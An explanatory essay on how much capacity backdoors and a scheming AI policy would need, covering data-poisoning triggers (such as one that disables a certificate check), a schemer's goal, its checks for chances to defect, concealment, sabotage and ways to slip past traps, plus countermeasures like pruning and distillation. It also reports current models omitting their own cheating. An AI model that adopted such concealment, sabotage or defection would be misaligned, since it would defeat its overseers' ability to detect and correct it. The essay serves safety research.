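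In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits. They measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the sequences with the trained model's help, and used the largest total saving as the model's capacity. This came to about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

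*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But the figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with a different set of small transformers and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter. All these figures reflect how much the models learned to store, and better training might let them store more.

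### Beyond the limit

In the random-sequence experiments, total storage stopped rising once the data exceeded the model's capacity, so with more sequences the model memorized less of each one on average. When there was too much real text to memorize, models memorized less of each passage and learned more general patterns. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a full model has to share information between examples to save room.

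Large language models train on far more information than they can store. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token carries about 3 bits of information that the model can't predict, the text contains about 45 trillion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 billion bits, less than a thousandth of that. The models of Souly and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 60 bits of such information, which is also well above 3.6, yet they still learned a backdoor from 250 documents.

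A model that has no spare capacity can therefore still learn a new rule. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss most, so a useful rule can displace details that lower it less.

How much a model retains from training also depends on the surrounding text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven junk tokens with every token of useful facts. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the model's capacity for such facts fell by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of the useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2. A trigger phrase marks every poisoned document in a similar way, which may help a model learn from so few of them.

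### The share of an 8-billion-parameter model

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of an 8-billion-parameter model a short conditional rule would take up. An example of such a rule is "if this phrase appears in the docstring, disable the certificate check". The estimate rests on five assumptions:

- The model already knows how to disable the check, so it has to store only the trigger and the link to that ability.
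- The rule takes 2,000 bits. A nine-token trigger takes about 150, so this leaves ample room for the response and its exceptions.
- Storage rates measured for facts and random sequences also apply to rules.
- Rates from small models hold at 8 billion parameters, and every parameter can store information.
- Training stores the rule as compactly as it stores facts.

The table shows the result at four storage rates. The lowest combines the rate for 100 exposures with the twentyfold loss from junk.

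| Bits per parameter | Parameters the rule takes | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (100 exposures, with junk) | 40,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.8 (lowest measured capacity) | 2,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 2 (facts, 1,000 exposures) | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 3.6 (random sequences) | about 560 | 1 in 14 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold a billion random birth dates. If those dates filled the model, the rule would displace about 125 of them, and a test of a few thousand dates would almost certainly not detect the loss.

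The assumption about compact storage is the most doubtful, since the detector in Gaperon was spread over many attention heads. But even if the rule took a thousand times as many parameters as a rate of 2 bits per parameter implies, it would need a million parameters, or about 0.01% of the model. The first assumption could matter more, because a behavior that required 100 million bits of new knowledge would take 50 million parameters at the same rate. That is 0.6% of the model, and might cause a measurable loss in a model with no spare capacity.

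These parameters need not be separate from the rest of the model, because the estimate concerns only the amount of information.

### Experiments that vary the size of the model

To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to hold a hidden behavior fixed while changing a model's width or how much else it has to store. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect these changes to have an effect. It defines the memorization capacity of a type of classifier as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that the classifier can memorize on top of its real task. The backdoor attacks it studies are impossible if this number is zero, and an attacker can plant k backdoors at once if it is at least k.

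A backdoor therefore needs spare capacity in some sense, but not necessarily idle neurons, because the theorem is about which functions a classifier can represent.

Experiments confirm that very small models resist backdoors. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studied models that match images with text, an attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and always worked with 30 million.

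Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, came closest to the experiment needed. They studied federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. One attacker taught an image classifier to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The attack was harder to carry out in a network with half the usual width and easier in a wider one.

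They also tried to plant a backdoor in a small language network that judged whether tweets were positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make the network label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. They varied the network's width from 25 to 200 units. The backdoor was easy to plant at 100 units or more and became harder to plant below that.

An attack that becomes difficult below a certain width is what one would expect if the network ran out of idle neurons. But interference also grows as a network gets narrower, and four widths are too few to tell a sudden change from a steady one. The result is harder to interpret because averaging in honest users' updates can erase the attacker's changes. The narrow networks were also worse at their main task, and the experiment tested how well the attack worked at each width, not how much it reduced performance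 on the main task.

In one experiment with Llama, Souly and colleagues varied how much the model was trained on clean examples before it saw poisoned ones. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end, after the clean examples. With less clean training beforehand, fewer poisoned examples were enough. This could mean that the clean examples had used up some of the model's spare capacity, but a few thousand examples would fill very little of a model with 8 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that the clean training moved the weights to a point from which the backdoor was harder to learn.

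No published experiment appears to have varied a modern language model's width or load, kept the hidden behavior fixed, and measured any loss in the model's other abilities.

### A deciding experiment

Such an experiment would work best in small models, where a hidden behavior can take up a noticeable share of the capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a transformer with 1 million parameters can hold about 125,000 random birth dates, ignoring the bits needed for the names. Researchers could plant a trigger that makes the model give a different random date for 1,250 of these people. This would take about 20,000 bits, or 1% of the model's capacity. They could test every remaining date instead of a sample, so a loss of 0.1% would mean more than 100 wrong answers.

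The researchers would then vary the load by teaching models of the same size between 30,000 and 150,000 dates. Separately, they would vary the width while keeping the number of dates per parameter constant, which distinguishes the effect of crowding from that of size. Each combination needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data may differ by more than the backdoor's effect.

Each backdoored model would need three comparison models:

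- One with equally long training but no new content, to measure the effect of the extra training.
- One that learns the dates of 1,250 more people without any trigger, to measure the cost of storing the same amount of information openly.
- One with a trigger that makes it give a person's birth city instead of the birth date. All the models would have learned these cities beforehand, so this trigger only redirects existing knowledge.

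The most informative results would come from models below their storage limit, because under any account, a full model has to lose something to store 20,000 bits of new content. Below the limit, hidden dates stored in idle neurons should cause no extra errors until those neurons run out, whereas dates stored in shared neurons should gradually cause more errors as the load rises or the width falls. Removing the idle neurons, as in the pruning experiments, would be a second test. If reuse is the main factor, the trigger for birth cities should cause almost no extra errors at any load.

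Because the trigger is rare, interference might still be too small to see in ordinary prompts. The researchers should also add the trigger to questions about people whose dates it does not change. They would train the model to answer these questions correctly for some of the people, then test it on the others. If the trigger's detector shares neurons with ordinary facts, the trigger should cause extra errors on the test questions, and more of them in narrower models, whereas a detector in idle neurons should cause none.

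## What each account implies for the cost of a scheming policy

A backdoor only has to recognize a trigger and respond to it. A scheming policy also needs a long-term goal, reasoning that links this goal to good performance in training, and a way to tell when to stop performing well. Carlsmith's 2023 report estimates the resources some of these parts would need, and the amounts are so small that training may not be sensitive to them.

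### Carlsmith's two estimates

A scheming model may have a simpler goal than an honest one. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to seek power, so training could settle on whichever is simplest to encode. A model that values honesty for its own sake needs that particular goal, which may be more complicated.

Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save. It considers a model with a trillion parameters, and assumes that the model uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves at most a million parameters per concept, or 0.0001% of the model. Even a schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save no more than this.

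The saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, if only to pass as honest. The schemer and the honest model then differ only in which concept serves as the goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, each stored at its own address. An address needs at most 50 bits on average, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's parameters. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture of goals as addresses.

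His other estimate is of the disadvantage from the extra reasoning. He considers a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. If a schemer needs at least ten of these steps to conclude that it should perform well in training, and only then starts on the task, it loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on the task.

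The reasoning takes a share of computation a thousand times larger than the share of parameters that a simpler goal saves. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the reasoning counts against scheming more than the simpler goal counts in its favor. But the two shares are in different units, and nobody knows how training weighs computation against parameters. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". He is unsure how it applies to models that process information in loops, that reason about their goals in parallel with the task, or that can store a decision in memory instead of reaching it again for every input.

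The 0.1% also depends on the shape of the network. At ten steps per layer, the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has only 320 serial steps across its 32 layers, so ten steps are about 3% of the total. The figure would be lower if the schemer reasoned in parallel with the task. Ten steps correspond to one layer of Carlsmith's network. If the schemer's reasoning occupied 1% of that layer's neurons while the others worked on the task, it would use only 0.001% of the computation and might not delay the task at all.

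Whether differences this small matter depends on training slack. Carlsmith thinks larger influences could easily outweigh both, such as how much written reasoning developers allow a model or how early they stop training. In that case, neither estimate should much change our initial probability that training produces schemers.

### Storage cost and running cost

A behavior takes up storage capacity whether or not it ever runs. When it runs, it also uses computation, such as serial steps or tokens of written reasoning. The accounts differ on storage. If the behavior is stored in idle neurons, it would take no capacity from other features until those neurons run out. If it shares neurons with other features, those features would lose some capacity. If it reuses what the network has already learned, there would be little more to store.

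These accounts of storage don't settle how much computation a scheming policy needs when it runs. A step through a spare neuron takes as long as a step through one already in use, and a model that reuses its planning ability to think about escape can't use the same steps to solve an equation. Interference depends on both how features are stored and which ones are active, since only active features interfere with others.

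Carlsmith compares the storage a goal requires with the computation the reasoning requires. He notes, however, that the reasoning may also need weights of its own, in which case both can be measured in parameters. In a trillion-parameter model with 1,000 equal layers, 1% of one layer is 10 million parameters, ten times his upper limit for the saving from a simpler goal. Even the 1,000 parameters estimated earlier for a short conditional rule are 20 times the 50 that a shorter address would save. So unless the reasoning can reuse almost all the weights it needs, a schemer may not be simpler than an honest model.

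How strongly training penalizes slow reasoning is a separate dispute. In a comment under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a reader argued that training penalizes slow reasoning only if the slowness lowers reward. The post's author agreed that this happens in some cases, such as when long answers are penalized, but pointed out that a transformer's depth limits the number of serial steps in a single pass, whatever the reward. Gradient descent may also favor shorter computations independently of reward.

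### The four parts of a scheming policy

The table sets out the cost of each part under each account.

| Part | Idle neurons | Shared neurons | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Doesn't fit, because a goal that guides ordinary behavior is active on ordinary inputs | Takes up some capacity, but causes little interference if its strength is constant | A link to a concept the model already has |
| Decision to perform well in training | Doesn't fit if the model repeats the reasoning during training | Interference each time the model reasons it through | Existing planning ability, applied to a new end |
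| Check for an opportunity | No interference if a simple detector is enough and stays silent | Anything from negligible to constant, depending on how often the check runs | Existing knowledge of the situation, plus a rule for acting on it |
| Concealment | No interference until the model has something to hide | Interference during sabotage and cover-ups | Existing ability to mislead |

Every goal-directed model needs some goal, so scheming adds only the difference between the schemer's goal and the one the model would otherwise have had. A goal that is active at the same strength on every input shifts each readout by a fixed amount, which training can cancel by adjusting the biases. The worked example in the theory section left out this correction. With it, a constantly active goal adds little error even in a crowded layer, although it still takes up some of the layer's capacity.

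A model could work out once that performing well serves its goal and then store the conclusion. In Carlsmith's view, this would spare the model from repeating the reasoning, but the stored conclusion would take up parameters. Carlsmith also thinks that once the conclusion produces good behavior by itself, training might keep it and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then perform well without scheming.

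Scheming may also hurt a model's performance indirectly. Carlsmith compares two equally capable people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will eventually get paid. The enthusiast probably becomes the better bricklayer, because he develops tastes and habits suited to the work. A schemer might likewise do worse than a model that cares about its tasks directly. Carlsmith finds this speculative and gives it little weight.

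A schemer has to check repeatedly whether it could get away with defecting. Carlsmith considers this harder than the decision, at least for models only somewhat better than humans, because developers can stage fake opportunities and control most of what the model sees. He compares the schemer's position to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly try to trick people into revealing such plans. Too much checking distracts from the task and lowers reward, but with too little, the schemer may miss real opportunities or walk into a trap. According to *The behavioral selection model*, schemers that can't tell traps from real opportunities may lose their influence through further training, or developers may take them out of deployment.

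A schemer that behaves well until a clear opportunity arises has almost nothing to conceal. Scheming takes more work if the model also sabotages its tasks beforehand, for instance by putting backdoors into the code it writes, because it has to do the damage, avoid detection and keep its explanations consistent. As Carlsmith points out, a spy who only pretends to be loyal can act like any other employee, unlike a saboteur. Sabotage also directly reduces the model's reward when it departs from what training rewards.

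Current models may already have much of the ability to conceal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they often fail to mention their own cheating, even to users who would clearly want to know. Some of this is probably not deliberate, because a later model that continues the work can believe an earlier misleading write-up. But a schemer would not have to learn to write misleading reports from scratch.

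### Why backdoors understate the interference

The experiments described earlier mostly concern behaviors that are inactive on almost every input. A scheming policy that checks every input for opportunities is active on all of them. Its features respond to signs of training, monitoring and possible access. Because the strength of these features changes from one input to the next, biases can't cancel the interference they cause.

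Even with the best bias, a feature that is active at strength 1 on half of all inputs adds about 250,000 times as much mean squared error to another readout as a feature of the same strength that is active on one input in a million. If a layer is crowded, the near absence of side effects in backdoored models is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of a scheming policy. Only the part of the policy that runs when the model defects closely resembles a backdoor.

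If the constant check caused measurable harm, it would produce errors on ordinary inputs and raise the loss, so training would push against it. Training could remove the check or move its features to directions where they interfere less with useful ones. Developers would probably not see the harm in test scores. They could detect it only by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that doesn't scheme, and if they had that model, they would use it instead.

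### How cheap could the check be?

A schemer doesn't need to run the whole check on every input. It could use a simple filter that starts the check only when something unusual appears, such as access to its own weights. Suppose the full check uses 100 features, each active on half of the inputs where the check runs. If the filter starts the check on one input in a thousand, the average interference is about 500 times lower than if the check ran on every input, but still about 500 times higher than for a backdoor with 100 features that are each active once in a million inputs.

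The filter could be stricter still and react only to an unmistakable opportunity. The check would then need hardly more capacity than a backdoor's detector, and it could sit in idle neurons. But Carlsmith doubts that waiting for such a moment is a good strategy for a schemer. The moment may never come, and in the meantime the model's good work may help humans close off the opportunities that remain. A stricter filter therefore reduces the capacity that scheming requires, but it probably also makes scheming less effective.

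A better reply is that a schemer could reuse features the model already has. A model that works on long tasks has reason to track who gave it an instruction, which tools it has and how someone will judge the result. A schemer could use the same features to recognize its opportunities. These features would be active in an honest model too, so the interference they cause would not count as a cost of scheming. Scheming would add only the link from "nobody can stop this" to defection, and that link can stay inactive.

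This reply works only if ordinary tasks make the model represent what a schemer needs to know. Recognizing that a message comes from a test helps with many tasks, but few tasks benefit from judging whether several copies of a model could coordinate a takeover. The less a schemer's judgments resemble those its ordinary tasks require, the more separate machinery it has to add and run.

### Reasoning models and the cost of speed

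Carlsmith's calculation covers a single pass through a network. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and it makes another pass for every token. Over an answer of 10,000 tokens, the network in Carlsmith's calculation could perform up to 100 million serial steps. If the model decided only once to perform well in training, and the decision took ten steps, it would use 0.00001% of that total. If the model instead wrote the decision out in 50 tokens, it would take up 0.5% of the text, and a human could read it.

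*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post from late 2025, argues that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train this model to solve problems, without any pressure to keep harmful content out of its chain of thought. The post proposes starting similar training with a model that already begins its chain of thought with a short passage of scheming. Its author gives a 75% probability that training would not remove the scheming, even with a mild penalty on length.

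Part of the reason is that training explores poorly. The method used for R1-Zero generates several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens. An 80% chance of detecting a 50-token passage's effect on length, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 56,000 answers with the passage and as many without it. Large training runs can produce that many answers. But if every answer begins with the passage, there are no answers without it for comparison, and the penalty will shorten other parts of the answer instead.

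The prediction is about an experiment that the post only proposes. But if a visible passage of text could survive a length penalty, it would be even harder for the penalty to remove a few steps inside the network, because they add no tokens. Pressure for speed would then offer little protection against scheming in reasoning models, whichever account of storage is right.

The post's author nevertheless thinks scheming has become less likely, for reasons that have little to do with speed:

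- Most of what a reasoning model knows comes from pre-training on human text. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to teach a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) to reason like the finished one, which suggests that reinforcement learning adds little information. The chain of thought therefore stays close to human reasoning, which rarely involves a secret plan behind the solution of a math problem.
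- The same weights produce short answers and long chains of thought. If developers train a model to behave well in its short answers, some of that character should carry over to its longer reasoning.
- Almost all of reinforcement learning goes into getting better at tasks the model is already trying to solve. Making a model try hard takes perhaps a few kilobytes of information. And because it doesn't know how training will grade it, guessing at the grader is probably less efficient than learning good working habits.

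These arguments are mostly about reuse. If training selects from characters the model has learned from text, a diligent and honest one is already available and gets good results. By the same reasoning, a scheming character is also easy to select when something favors it, and the author expects that a few megabytes of examples could teach a model a human-like form of scheming. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a full megabyte would take only about 4 million parameters. A large model has room for either character, so in this argument the outcome depends on what training rewards.

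The author's estimate fell from about 25% in 2022 to about 15%. It concerns the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold, and it takes into account the measures people might use against scheming. Carlsmith also arrived at about 25%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it is for a model somewhat better than humans that developers train with baseline methods.

### Objections to the argument from reasoning models

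The post had cited as evidence that reasoning models don't show scheming in their chains of thought. One of the researchers behind a study of anti-scheming training objected in the comments. The commenter said that an experimental OpenAI model in that study reasoned at length in many environments about what the reward might be, and did so more as reinforcement learning went on. The post's author replied that these environments contained prompts that hinted at scheming, and added that qualification to the post.

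The commenter did not accept the distinction. In one of the tests, the model had no assigned goal and found documents stating that a high score would block its deployment and lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The commenter instead suggested that R1 did not scheme because current models lack coherent, hidden, long-term goals, since developers have not yet trained them much on long tasks. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, likewise describes current models as mostly lacking coherent goals that persist across contexts.

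If this explanation is right, the absence of scheming in R1's reasoning is evidence about its goals, the first of the four parts, but not about the cost of the other three. A model without a long-term goal has no reason to scheme, however low the cost.

The commenter and the post's author also disagreed about how human the reasoning is. The commenter had found some chains of thought so hard to interpret that the researchers spent a lot of time debating what they meant. The post's author gave a 70% probability that older models would understand the topic of at least 99% of chains of thought. The commenter answered that knowing the topic is not enough to tell whether a model is sabotaging research on it.

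Another reader pointed out that nonhuman computations can produce human-looking text. The post's author agreed, but thinks dangerous scheming probably takes more serial steps than a single pass allows. If so, a schemer would have to put part of its reasoning into text, and the network's limited depth would make scheming harder to hide. This obstacle would be weaker if the text became hard to read or models learned to pass information between steps without words.

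The argument may also become less relevant with time. In later comments that discuss models from 2026, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, expects future AIs to be "much less anchored in the human prior" than current ones. He sees perhaps a 20% chance that they become much more misaligned than the people controlling them. If he is right about the trend, the first of the post's three reasons will weaken, and the speed penalties the post dismisses would not replace that reason.

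### Would less capacity remove a scheming policy?

If hidden behaviors need spare capacity, developers might remove them by taking that capacity away. The experiments on this used planted backdoors, so the two accounts can only give predictions about scheming.

Pruning idle neurons removed several backdoors from image classifiers with little harm to their ordinary performance. The spare-capacity account predicts that pruning would remove at most part of a scheming policy. It could remove a response that runs only when the model defects, but not the goal, the decision or a frequent check, because the model also uses those on ordinary inputs. If the policy shares neurons with ordinary abilities, pruning enough to remove it would damage those abilities too. If the policy reuses the model's existing knowledge of deception, pruning might cut the link from that knowledge to defection, if the link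 happened to run through idle neurons, but would leave the knowledge intact.

Ranking neurons by their usefulness instead of their activity may make matters worse. Unlike a backdoor, which contributes nothing to ordinary performance, a schemer's goal is the reason it performs well. Removing the neurons that carry the goal or the decision could lower its scores at first, so a method that protects performance would tend to keep them. If they were removed, retraining might restore good performance with or without the goal.

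Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If no example shows the teacher defecting, the student has no direct opportunity to learn to defect, regardless of where the teacher stored that behavior. The student could learn to perform well for reasons different from the teacher's. But if the examples include reasoning about the teacher's goal, the student may learn the goal too. If the student began as a model trained on human text, it already has the abilities that a scheming policy would reuse.

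The late-2025 post suggests how much ability would be lost in distillation. If a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to pass on a model's reasoning, developers could check the transcripts, then train a fresh base model on them to give it most of that skill. A few megabytes of English is several hundred thousand words, which a small team could read. The new model would lack whatever the transcripts didn't cover. Distilling into a much smaller model would lose more, since it would also have less room for facts.

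Developers could also train a model with fewer parameters from the start. On the spare-capacity account, this is the ideal remedy, because hidden behaviors would lose their room before useful ones did. On the superposition account, a smaller model first loses the features that contribute least to the training objective, and the scheming policy may not be among them. Suppose the policy takes up 0.001% of the model's capacity, and features that contribute less than it does take up 5%. Capacity would have to shrink by about 5% before the policy was next to go, so the model would lose thousands of times as much ordinary capacity as the policy occupied.

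If a scheming policy reuses the model's existing abilities, a smaller parameter budget might remove only abilities and leave the policy in place. The policy needs very few parameters of its own, and it relies on planning, knowledge of people and knowledge of its situation, which also make the model useful. A tight budget also encourages reuse, because reusing an ability takes fewer parameters than storing a second copy.

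If schemers have simpler goals, as Carlsmith thinks likely, a shortage of parameters slightly favors them, at least until their extra reasoning takes more parameters than their simpler goals save. But a shortage of serial steps works against them. Carlsmith mentions several ways to create such a shortage: putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in text that humans can read, and setting traps that take more thought to recognize.

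Some of these measures conflict. A strong penalty on the length of a chain of thought could move reasoning from the text into the network's activations, where people can't simply read it. Asking for readable plans avoids this but gives the model more tokens to think with. Better traps seem the most promising of the four because they make the check more demanding, which only a schemer has to perform, and barely affect an honest model's abilities.

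Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive alignment Carlsmith discusses, is pessimistic about favoring fast algorithms. As developers build larger models, algorithms have more computation available, so slow but simple ones become easier to run. Choosing the smallest model that fits its data would favor speed, but in some experiments models of that size do worst on new data. Rohin Shah has objected that current language models don't fit their training data completely, so this result may not apply to them. Carlsmith worries about competitiveness, because several of these measures come close to using less capable models in general, which would also reduce scheming.
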